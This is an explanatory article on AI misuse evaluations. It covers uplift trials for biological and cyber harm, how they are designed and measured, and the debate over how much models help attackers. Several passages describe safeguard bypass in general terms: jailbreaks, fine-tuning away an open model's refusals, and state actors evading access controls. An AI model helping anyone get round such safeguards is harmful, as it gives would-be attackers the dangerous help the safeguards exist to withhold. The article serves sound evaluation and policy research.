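# Evaluating what users can do with an AI model: access to information, uplift and safeguard bypass

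## What these evaluations ask and how uplift is defined

AI safety evaluations test whether an AI model could contribute to serious harm. Developers, independent research groups and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run them before a model is released. Most of the models tested are large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Tests for deliberate misuse focus on biological and chemical weapons and on cyberattacks, because these could cause harm on a very large scale.

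Testers can evaluate a model by itself or study the people using it, a distinction that comes from *AI Safety Evaluations* (2025), Friedland's explainer for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In a model safety evaluation, testers give the model questions or tasks and grade its responses to answer the question "is the model capable?" In a contextual safety evaluation, they look at what happens in the world once people have access to the model, such as how often those people complete a task, to answer the question "is the model useful?"

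The answers to these questions can differ for the same model. A model may pass a difficult virology exam but give a would-be attacker only what they could have found in a few evenings of searching. It may also give correct instructions that the attacker lacks the skill to follow. An exam score cannot distinguish these cases from one where the model makes a real difference to what the attacker can do.

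CSET gives five questions for contextual evaluations, all of them about users:

- What can a user with access to the model do? Here the tester observes a person and a model working together, and the result depends on both. Someone who asks poor questions can make a strong model look weak.
- Does the model make necessary information easier to get, supply information that was unavailable before, or perform a specific task? Easier access saves time for a person who would have found the material anyway, whereas unavailable information can decide whether that person gets anywhere at all. A model that performs the task may spare the user from having to understand it. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), which has since become the AI Security Institute, pointed to coaching as well. It found that web search and LLMs often gave users about the same information, but that in some cases an LLM could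 talk a user through a problem in a way that went beyond search.
- Does access raise a malicious actor's chance of success, or widen the range of options that the actor considers? Successes are easy enough to count. Options are harder, because when the organisers of a study assign everyone the same task, nobody has occasion to think of a different one.
- Does the user's expertise change any of these answers? An explanation that rescues a beginner may add nothing for a specialist, while a specialist may get a lot out of a hint that a beginner could not follow.
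- Can an adversary break through the restrictions on the model? To find out, testers play the attacker themselves, a practice that goes by the name of red-teaming.

### The safeguards

Safeguards are measures that keep users from getting harmful help from a model, and some are built into the model itself. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the model's training text and then train the model to refuse harmful requests. The AI company Reflection did both for its model Beam, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), but the filters covered material such as sexual content and personal data, and Reflection left detection tailored to individual harms for later. Beam is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download it and run it on their own machines, so Reflection cannot count on monitoring or blocking its users after release.

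A company that keeps its model on its own servers can add safeguards around it. Classifiers are separate programs that scan requests and replies for signs of danger. When one flags something, the system may block the reply or, as with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, switch to a less capable model. These switches also affect people asking ordinary health questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's testing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the safety document that accompanies the release) lists further measures: controls on who gets an exemption from the classifiers, payments to outsiders who report weaknesses, threat intelligence, a rapid response to new jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A jailbreak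 is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Some jailbreaks work for only a single task, while a universal jailbreak works on most or all harmful requests in a domain.

### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is the change in what a person achieves because of access to a model, compared with a baseline of the tools they would otherwise use, usually the internet without AI models. The same person can't make the same first attempt both with and without a model, so the organisers of an uplift trial randomly assign people to two groups, one with the model and one with only the baseline tools. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in skill, patience and everything else, so a difference in their results is evidence of the model's effect.

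Let p1 be the share of people who succeed with the model and p0 the share who succeed with the baseline. Uplift then has two common forms:

- as a difference, p1 − p0
- as a ratio, p1 / p0

In an invented example, 2% of people with no scientific training complete a difficult laboratory task with the internet alone, and 6% complete it with the internet and a model. The difference is 4 percentage points and the ratio is 3. A journalist could truthfully write that the model triples the success rate or that 94% of people fail even with its help, and the two statements would give readers different impressions.

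It is safest to have p0 and p1 themselves, because their ratio doesn't show the scale of the change and their difference doesn't show the starting point. A rise from 0.002% to 0.006% triples the success rate but adds only 40 successes per million attempts. A rise from 50% to 54% adds 4 percentage points but barely changes anyone's prospects.

Differences between low success rates are also hard to measure. Suppose a trial has 100 people in each group, and 2 succeed without the model and 6 with it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, roughly the range of values that fit the data, runs from about −1 to +9 points, so the organisers could not rule out that the model had no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 370 people in each group. Most real trials are smaller. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*,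 Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about their uplift studies and found a median of 110 participants, with only three studies above 1,000. A trial with 110 people can detect a large effect on a task that a fair share of them complete, but it has little power to detect changes in the rare successes that matter for catastrophic misuse.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI. The invented trial would then need about 630 people per group. The paper also gives a template sentence that any sound result should fit. With 1,000 people in each group, the invented result would read: "Among adults without scientific training, assignment to the model raised the task completion rate by 4 percentage points (95% interval roughly 2 to 6), compared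 with the internet alone, over eight weeks, and any wider claim needs more evidence."

Others define uplift differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, researchers at RAND, a US policy research institute, count any gain in human performance from access to AI, whereas the AI Safety Institute tied the term to bad actors and harmful tasks. Anthropic has used it for weapons risks without defining how to measure it. OpenAI seldom uses the word, and has applied it to the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift more specifically, as the marginal increase in a non-specialist's ability to plan or carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack,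 relative to public tools alone.

The word "uplift" also implies a gain. Paskov and colleagues call it a misnomer because some studies find no improvement in human performance. The effect can also be negative, with p1 below p0. In 2024, the AI Safety Institute observed that LLMs were frequently wrong and might leave a novice worse off.

### The choices behind a trial

The designers of an uplift trial have to decide who takes part, what the comparison group may use, whether the model's safeguards are on, what task everyone attempts and how to grade it. Each choice can distort the result. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) sensibly argues that no design is right in general and that the choices should follow the threat model, an account of who might do harm and by what steps.

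Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so students, professionals or company staff stand in for them. Even "novices" differ widely between studies. For biology, Gupta and colleagues required participants to have completed at least one college-level course in a field such as microbiology or genetics, but excluded anyone who had finished a life sciences degree. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the novices were 10 people from fields such as philosophy and English and 47 people with technical backgrounds who could program, all classified by self-report. Some had already worked on testing or prompting language models, which probably made them better at getting help from a model than a typical beginner. Convenience samples can be even less representative. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues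 (2025) warn that employees of an AI company may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers.

A user's skill with AI affects uplift separately from their skill in biology. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but possibly a good deal for the same person after six months of learning. A trial with untrained users may therefore understate what they will get from the same model in a year. Organisers can teach participants to use AI, but if they teach only the group with the model, the lessons may also convey some subject knowledge and inflate the measured uplift. McCaslin and colleagues therefore suggest teaching both groups.

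The baseline determines p0, and keeping it free of AI help takes work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on laptops that the organisers supplied. One group had the ordinary internet, with LLMs blocked on both the laptops and the network. The other group had the internet and LLMs, so the comparison measured what the models added to search. The groups are harder to separate outside a controlled room, because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. McCaslin and colleagues note that some evaluators specify "2023 level" online resources to get around this. Cheating is also easier than in a drug trial, since anyone in the comparison group can open a chatbot at home. Organisers often make it more tempting by offering bonuses for success, which they do because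 real attackers would be highly motivated. AI answers in search results and cheating both raise p0 and make uplift look smaller than it is.

Some developers choose another baseline. Reflection judged Beam by marginal risk, meaning whether its release would add to existing dangers. It rated the model "Limited", which means in part that Beam does not materially widen the range of threats relative to comparable open-weight models. This baseline suits a narrow question about one release, because withholding a model protects nobody if people can already download an equally capable one. But if every developer compares its new model with the last one, each increase in risk can look small while the total grows. One practitioner described this to Paskov and colleagues as a "boiling frog" problem.

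A trial with safeguards on tests the product as the public uses it, and a low score may mean only that the model refused. To test what the underlying model could contribute if someone got past the safeguards or stole the weights, developers make a helpful-only model, a version with its refusals removed. Anthropic used such a version of Mythos 5.1 in its uplift trials and red-teaming because refusals would otherwise have lowered the scores. The helpful-only version still occasionally refused or underperformed on harmful biology tasks, and Anthropic thinks that some of the poor scientific judgement its red-teamers noticed may be more pronounced in that version.

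The gap between the two conditions can be wide. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, as the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains, but Fable has added classifiers. In cyber tests of the previous generation, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of the older Claude Opus 4.8 on skills such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Fable 5 did only about as well as Opus 4.8, because its classifiers passed cyber requests to that model. A result is therefore nearly impossible to interpret without knowing the state of the safeguards. Developers can also change safeguards without notice during a study. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues saw refusals increase in what was nominally the same model.

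The task has to be harmless, so participants in a laboratory study may handle a benign organism in place of a dangerous one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* used five tasks that together model a workflow in genetics. A substitute task may be easier or harder than the real one, and it is difficult to tell which. Organisers also have to limit the methods participants can use, if only because no laboratory stocks equipment for all of them. A model that gives no uplift with the chosen method may still give uplift with another. Short studies are limited in a similar way, since what a novice can learn from a model in two days is weak evidence of what the same novice could learn in six months.

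Grading is simplest when a task has a plain result, such as a finished laboratory step, but written plans need judges. Gupta and colleagues collected four to six expert ratings of each plan, from people who did not know whether a model had helped. The experts scored accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales and estimated the chance that each stage would succeed. Uplift on a measure counted as "material" only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan with the model from scratch and when they used it to revise a plan of their own. This strict rule makes chance results less likely to count, but it also makes "no material uplift" a weaker finding than "no uplift", because a model that helped a great deal with revision alone would not satisfy it.

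Scores can be biased even when graders don't know the source of a plan. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cautions that AI can raise a score through fluent or lengthy prose without making the plan any better. Participants also know whether they have a model, and may try harder or give up sooner as a result.

Some scores called "uplift" involve no comparison group. In red-teaming, Anthropic has experts rate a model's help from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights on the level of a world-leading expert). The experts judge the baseline from memory and experience, so p0 is not measured. For some questions, their informed judgement may still be the best evidence available.

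### Lower barriers, higher ceilings

CSET distinguishes two ways a model can make misuse worse. "Lowering the barrier to misuse" means letting a user complete a task more quickly or efficiently, as when a student uses a model to do work that used to require a trained biologist. "Raising the ceiling of misuse" means letting a user bring about a more dangerous outcome, as when a team of experienced biologists uses a model to design something more dangerous than they could have designed without it.

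Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons roughly follow the same distinction. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons. CB-2 covers models that could replace scarce experts in developing novel ones. The match is only rough because a model past CB-2 would also lower a barrier, since a well-funded team would no longer have to recruit one of a handful of specialists.

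Comparing p1 and p0 works better for studying barriers than ceilings. To study a barrier, researchers fix the task and count how many people complete it. At the ceiling, p0 may be zero because nobody succeeds without the model, which leaves the ratio p1/p0 undefined. There are also too few leading specialists in the world to fill two groups of several hundred. For CB-2, Anthropic therefore relies on small panels of experts and on automated tests.

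In both cases, the measurements are proxies. No evaluator lets anyone carry out an attack, so each measures an earlier result, such as a correct answer, a convincing written plan or a finished laboratory step with a harmless organism. RAND's 2024 study of attack planning graded written plans. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their experts' estimates of success are projections, because nobody executed the plans. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* recommends checking with domain experts that a proxy corresponds to the path to harm.

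A trial's success rate can be higher or lower than a real attacker's chance of success. Participants don't have to evade the police or buy restricted materials, which improves their chances. But they have only a few days or weeks and one permitted route, while a determined attacker could take years and try several. So even if the 6% in the invented example came from a real and well-run trial, nobody could use it to work out how many attacks would succeed.

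## Four views of how much models help people cause harm

Nobody can count attacks in a trial, so any estimate of how much models add to the danger depends on a judgement about what stops attackers now. A chatbot could change a great deal if they lack information, but it changes much less if they lack hands-on skill, a laboratory or any wish to use a disease as a weapon. The debate has mostly been about biology. People hold four positions, and some hold more than one.

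### The added risk is small or unshown

Sceptics start from marginal risk, usually measured against what people could already do with other tools. The standard method for assessing it comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They wrote it for open-weight models, but the six steps apply just as well to other releases:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
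2. Establish how much risk exists without the model.
3. Establish what defences exist without it, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Gather evidence of what the model adds, given those risks and defences.
5. Work out how easily society could defend itself against the addition, including with the help of AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Leaving out a step can change the conclusion. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) describes the danger that open models can produce accurate information about pandemic pathogens. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the same information is on the internet, so the fourth step might show very little added risk. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six, but they add that an incomplete study may still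 be right.

The method doesn't always find that the risk is low. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for the automated search for software flaws, because attackers have had good tools for years and defenders can use the same models. But they judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made these much easier for non-experts to produce and good defences were hard to find. The cyber judgement is nearly three years old, and it depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. The framework also provides no way to weigh risks against benefits or to account for threats that nobody has thought of.

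Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, including Kapoor and Bommasani, applied this thinking to biology in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). They reviewed the public uplift studies and found that neither RAND's, with 45 participants, nor OpenAI's, with 100, had shown a statistically significant gain over the internet alone. Studies that small could easily have missed a moderate effect, so they don't establish that the gain is small.

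Peppin and colleagues also argue that getting information is only an early step in causing biological harm. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and the skill to make a biological agent and release it. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and materials. They knew of no study linking help with information to success at the later steps, and they called biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat".

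In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, explains why those later stages are so hard. The history of weapons programmes suggests that expertise is still necessary, although analysts since the 1980s have expected one technology after another to replace it. When the Soviet Union moved production of its anthrax weapon to a second site, the staff there had extensive written protocols and samples but still took five years. They closed the gaps in their knowledge only when the original scientists came to work beside them, and then needed three more years to adapt the process to local conditions.

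What was missing was tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that individuals, teams and organisations all hold some of it. Individuals sometimes have it without realising. A team has knowledge beyond what its members have individually, and loses it when they split up. Some is also part of how an organisation arranges its work. A secret programme has difficulty building tacit knowledge because the precautions that keep it hidden also keep its people from learning from one another. A model can offer more instructions, but a novice cannot tell which of them are wrong.

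Others doubt that many people want such weapons. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI interviewed biosecurity professionals, who described bioweapons as bad weapons that are hard to aim and time. Someone who wants to commit violence will nearly always do better with a bomb or a gun. AI may make bioweapons easier to build, but it also helps people plan other attacks, so bioweapons remain about as poor a choice by comparison.

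Olvera also asked two specialists how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities alone, while Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed mostly about how difficult one laboratory stage is and whether colleagues would notice someone working at night. Since specialists differ a hundredfold on how many people could do this today, nobody should be very confident about how much AI will increase the number.

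Neither Peppin and colleagues nor Kapoor and colleagues appear to have withdrawn their sceptical claims, though Peppin and colleagues limited their conclusion to the models of 2024 and warned against reading it as a dismissal. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan later wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that presents AI as a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies. In *Tacit Knowledge*, the second article in the series, Olvera reports that even the most sceptical interviewees thought general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually make expertise transferable.

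The AI companies did move. In 2024, OpenAI rated its o1 models a limited risk on the ground that they could not replace hands-on laboratory skills. By April 2025, as *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts, it had concluded that its models were approaching its "high" risk level. That December it described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*

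In contrast to Peppin and colleagues' review, published a month earlier, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concluded that there was growing evidence of lower barriers for both novices and experts. It added that key evidence on biological weapons stays confidential to prevent misuse. This confidentiality weakens the sceptics' case a little, since there may be good unpublished evidence of a risk that nobody has shown publicly. It also means asking outsiders to accept findings they can't check.

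### The barrier for novices is already falling

This view goes back to a class at MIT. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), from Kevin Esvelt's group, describes the class, in which students without scientific training were asked to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had named candidate pathogens and outlined how someone might obtain them. The researchers concluded that once scientists credibly identify a virus that could cause a pandemic, LLMs will make it accessible to many people, including people with little laboratory experience.

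Peppin and colleagues objected that the class had no baseline, because no second group of students spent the hour with a search engine. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that Esvelt co-founded, gave the publication Transformer one answer to this objection. He said that a person who has to search for the pieces will probably fail to find or assemble them, whereas a person with a chatbot can type a question and get everything put together. On this account, an untrained person may be unable to use information even when it is already public.

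The harder objection is the one about skill. In October 2026 SecureBio took it on directly with Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, which draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They argue that "tacit knowledge" lumps together abilities that take very different amounts of time to learn:

- Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without.
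- Carrying out a procedure in order and on time takes weeks to months, as does recognising common failures.
- Adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years.
- Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years.

Jia and colleagues accept that the need for expert judgement is a barrier for novices, but claim that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills that very large numbers of people already have. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in which teams engineer biological systems. Teenagers have also grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

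These figures show that the skills can be learned, but they are weaker evidence about an attacker working alone, because students have teachers, a stocked laboratory and no reason to hide their mistakes from the people around them. The argument also depends heavily on the premise that the simplest route needs only basic skills, which SecureBio could not prove in public without describing the route.

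Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to treating tacit knowledge as a set of tips and techniques, because that leaves out what teams and organisations know. The disagreement is partly about the kind of attack people have in mind. The Soviet cases involved weapons production inside large state programmes, while SecureBio worries about the least demanding attack one person could carry out. Both accounts could be correct about their own case, which would leave the question of which kind of attacker to plan for.

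The obvious evidence against SecureBio's view is a 153-person laboratory trial run by the non-profit Active Site, in which novices with mid-2025 models did not complete the core tasks significantly more often than novices with only the internet. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reply in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that wrong advice from the models explains some of the failure, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. This suggests that novices would do better with 2026 models, which is a good reason to run the trial again and test the prediction.

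Others share SecureBio's view. CSIS, a Washington think tank, writes in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* that the cost and expertise needed for bioweapons have fallen sharply for nearly a century and that AI is about to speed up the decline. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years. The respondents saw the main threat as a lower barrier for less-skilled actors and states. The survey measures opinion, however, and many respondents presumably rely on the same few studies.

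Both camps have a stake in the debate. SecureBio's work is evaluating biological risk, and Esvelt discloses in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025) that he has worked with Anthropic on evaluations. Some of Peppin's co-authors worked for the AI companies Cohere and Mistral, which have reason to prefer lighter rules.

The view has become more modest since 2023. Esvelt's group expected wide access as soon as someone identified a suitable agent, but SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* acknowledges that biological harm requires physical work with materials and equipment. It predicts that help from models will increase gradually, with no single clear line between safe and dangerous.

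### People with training matter first

Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, believes that evaluators have been studying the wrong people. In a January 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he distinguished five kinds of attacker: novices, highly capable individuals, and groups at three levels of capability. Most uplift studies have tested novices, partly because undergraduates are easy to find and cost little to recruit. Moulange expects the largest gains among skilled people who cannot yet do everything themselves.

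Wiblin suggested this might be because a person's chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as their expertise increases, flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat at the top. Advice moves everyone a little to the right on this curve, but only people on the steep part become much more likely to succeed.

A standard formula for such a curve is p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − d)), where s is the person's skill and d the difficulty of the task. Suppose that a model adds one unit of skill to everyone. For three invented people, the results are:

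| Starting point | Without the model | With the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far too little skill (s − d = −5) | 0.67% | 1.80% | 1.1 points | 2.7 |
| Nearly enough skill (s − d = −0.5) | 38% | 62% | 24 points | 1.6 |
| More than enough skill (s − d = 4) | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 points | 1.01 |

The person in the middle has by far the largest difference, but the novice has the largest ratio. Two analysts could therefore disagree about whom the same model helps most if one compares differences and the other compares ratios. A model also probably does not add the same amount of skill to everyone. A trained person asks better questions and catches more of the errors, which would strengthen Moulange's case.

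Who gains most from a model's advice also depends on the task. Novices may gain most when the attack is simple, but only a state programme might be close enough to making an unprecedented weapon for advice to matter. This is the best argument for a separate threshold on novel weapons, such as Anthropic's CB-2. A developer that tested only whether beginners could make known weapons could miss a model that enabled an expert team to make something worse. Moulange rejects the idea that nature produces the most dangerous pathogens, because engineers routinely improve on what nature provides.

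Another reason to test trained people is that they may benefit from each new model before beginners do. If so, by the time a trial with novices shows a benefit, people with partial training may have had the same help for a year or more. Moulange points to Anthropic's studies, in which participants with PhDs gained little from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and much more from Claude Opus 4.5.

There is a little historical support for this. The suspected author of the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, was a leading anthrax specialist at a US biodefence laboratory. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had doctors, engineers and microbiologists, and an estimated $1 billion. It sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop and harmed nobody. Olvera thinks this failure shows that money and degrees are not the same as the right experience. Someone who shares Moulange's view could answer that a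 group with staff, funds and a few specific gaps is the sort of user a good adviser would help most. Steph Batalis of CSET told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen bioattacks in history, too few to show whether a lack of knowledge is what holds people back.

The best reply to Moulange is that there are far more novices. The expected number of extra successful attacks from a group is roughly

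N × m × (p1 − p0)

where N is the size of the group, m the share who would attempt an attack, and p1 − p0 the uplift as a difference. Take 100 million untrained adults and 100,000 trained ones, and let one in a million of each make an attempt. That gives 100 untrained attackers and 0.1 trained ones. If a model raises the trained group's chance of success by 2 percentage points and the untrained group's by 0.001 points, the trained group contributes twice as much extra risk. Raise the second figure to 0.01 points and the untrained group contributes five times as much. No feasible trial could tell 0.001 from 0.01, so the relative importance of the two groups will remain a matter of judgement for some time. The sum also leaves out severity, and a trained attacker who succeeds would probably do more damage.

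Moulange wants evaluators to keep testing novices but stop neglecting everyone else. This view seems to be spreading. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices. The national security experts in the survey tended to worry more about novices, so there is no consensus.

### What counts is the system people can use

AI companies are the main holders of the fourth view, at least in practice, because it allows them to release a model they think would be dangerous without safeguards. The public can use the model only with its safeguards on, and these can make its answers much less useful for an attack, as Anthropic's cyber tests of Claude Fable 5 showed.

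On this view, the average increase in an attacker's chance of success is b × (p1 − p0), where b is the chance that the attacker gets the model's help despite the safeguards, and p1 and p0 are the chances of success with and without unrestricted help. If unrestricted help would add 4 percentage points and one attacker in twenty can get it, the average increase is 0.2 points. Reducing b may also be easier than keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model, because the same knowledge helps people who develop vaccines. Moulange, who is not enthusiastic about relying on safeguards alone, says the safeguards on closed models have improved enormously.

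But b differs from one attacker to another, and it is probably highest for the most dangerous ones. Bettelheim and Owens report that between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted five potential cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic did not take these as evidence of an imminent threat, but it did say that state actors of concern "routinely evade our access controls". Two of the cases involved research that makes dangerous viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Scientists also do this for legitimate reasons, so it may be hard to infer someone's motive from the content of their request.

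Anthropic has therefore changed its position somewhat, and now argues that protecting such content will require evidence of who users are and where they work, as well as enough retained data to spot misuse. The industry as a whole has changed more. In 2024 developers mostly reassured the public that their models could not do much harm. Some developers can no longer rule out such harm, so the reassurance now depends on their safeguards.

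Kapoor and colleagues warned in 2024 against assuming that closed models are automatically safer, because their safeguards can also fail. But a company can repair a closed model's safeguards or withdraw the model, whereas it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. According to Moulange, simple further training can undo an open model's refusals. The most promising alternative is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In early 2026, Moulange estimated that overcoming that protection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in computing. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, that cost would fall a hundredfold in two years, to a few thousand dollars.

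If that is right, safeguards on closed models mainly delay misuse. A delay of some months could be valuable if governments and companies use it to work on other defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens and developing broad vaccines. Moulange would fund one serious attempt at safeguards for open-weight models, a twelve-month technical working group, and move the money elsewhere if it failed.

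### Where the views make different predictions

Values explain some of this disagreement, such as how much inconvenience to researchers is worth a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe. But the four views also part on questions of fact:

- Does a model give users information that they could not otherwise get? Sceptics expect it to save time on material that is already public. SecureBio expects the facts to be mostly public too, but thinks that a novice could not have found and assembled them alone. Those who worry about trained users expect the valuable additions to be answers to specialised problems and, eventually, new designs. Companies that rely on safeguards can accept that the underlying model has such information, so long as the released system withholds it.
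- Do people succeed more often at practical work? SecureBio predicts that novices will, as models stop giving bad advice. Sceptics predict that gains on paper will mostly disappear at the laboratory bench. Moulange's view implies that trained people will improve well before novice trials show anything. On the safeguards view, success should rise with a helpful-only model and barely move with the public one.
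- How does expertise change the effect? Moulange expects a peak in the middle that moves upward as the task gets harder. For SecureBio, the advantage of prior training should shrink with each generation of models. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects experts to get some help with diagnosing problems and novices to get very little, with neither spared the hands-on work. The safeguards view makes no firm prediction here, except that expertise matters less if the system withholds dangerous help from everyone.
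- How strong are the safeguards? Anyone who would release a highly capable model on the strength of them has to predict that they will hold against determined attackers, and for long enough to matter. Those who worry about trained users expect them to stop amateurs more reliably than state-backed teams. Esvelt's group would add that open-weight models offer a way round them. For sceptics the answer matters least, because they think a jailbreak gives an attacker little that a library would not.

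## Does the model supply information that users could not otherwise get?

Sceptics often say that a chatbot only repeats what is already on the internet. Whether they are right depends on what the model does with the information. There are at least four possibilities:

- It retrieves a public fact, such as the sequence of a known gene.
- It gathers public facts from scattered places and connects them, for example in a protocol (step-by-step instructions for laboratory work).
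- It fits advice to the user's own problem, perhaps by working out from a photograph why an experiment failed. Scientists call this troubleshooting.
- It produces something that nobody has published, such as a new design.

Evaluators need separate tests and baselines for retrieval, protocol writing and troubleshooting. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, has examples for all three.

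To test retrieval, the Institute told models to fetch genetic sequences from online databases. In the easy version, the testers supplied the database keys. In the hard version, they described only the goal, so the model had to work out which sequences it needed before looking for them. The natural baseline is a person timed on the same task with a search engine, because both can find the information and they differ mostly in how long they take.

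The Institute graded the models' protocols for feasibility on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that an essential component is missing. It checked the scale by trying some of the protocols in a laboratory. The baseline is a group of similar people with only the internet, since they could in principle collect the same facts themselves. The Institute found that non-experts with a model were much more likely than this group to write a feasible protocol.

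For troubleshooting, the Institute compared models with PhD-level scientists, because someone whose experiment has failed would normally ask an experienced colleague. The experts scored 44% on the biology questions, and the best models scored almost 90% higher than that. But an expert baseline is too demanding for users who have no expert to ask. For someone working alone and in secret, even mediocre advice from a model may be better than what they could otherwise get.

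Evaluators have the most difficulty testing whether a model supplies unpublished information. They need a question whose answer they know but the public does not, and they can use that question only until someone publishes the answer and developers train new models on it.

### The 2023 class

The MIT class that started much of this debate tested retrieval and gathering together. Soice and colleagues divided students and instructors into three groups of three or four, excluding anyone with graduate training in the sciences. Each group had an hour and one computer with access to several chatbots, including GPT-4. The paper draws on what the groups reported at the end. Soice and colleagues describe the exercise as qualitative, without detailed records or repeated prompts.

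The class had no internet-only group for comparison. The students could use search engines on their own devices throughout, so it is unclear how much of their information came from the chatbots. They had also heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics before the class, and may have learned from them what to ask. A group with the same preparation and only a search engine might have found all, some or almost none of the same material in the hour.

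The paper contains some evidence for each of these guesses. The chatbots pointed to the same papers an expert would have chosen, and these were published, so students could have found them with a search engine. But choosing the right papers from thousands is difficult for someone with no training. The chatbots also missed a technical requirement a specialist would have known about, and the students were unlikely to notice the omission.

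Soice and colleagues recommended that developers leave the most dangerous publications out of training data. They estimated that these made up less than 1% of the papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Anyone could still read those papers in PubMed, so filtering helps only if the model's main contribution is to find the dangerous papers and connect them. If a search engine does this just as well, filtering would achieve very little.

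### The Virology Capabilities Test

The claim that everything is on the internet is weaker for troubleshooting. The best-known evidence comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, introduced in 2025.

*AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how SecureBio made its questions hard to look up. Virologists averaging nearly six years of research experience wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them. SecureBio also gave the questions to non-experts with web search and removed the ones the non-experts could answer. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

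For the human baseline, virologists averaged 22.1% on questions that SecureBio had matched to their specialisms. The strict scoring probably explains part of this low figure, because a multiple-response answer counts only if it includes every correct option and no incorrect one. With five options there would be 31 possible answers, so guessing would score about 3%. SecureBio gives another explanation, that the answer key represents agreement among several virologists. In its view, an individual virologist often departs from that agreement, while a model trained on the writing of the whole field is good at reproducing it.

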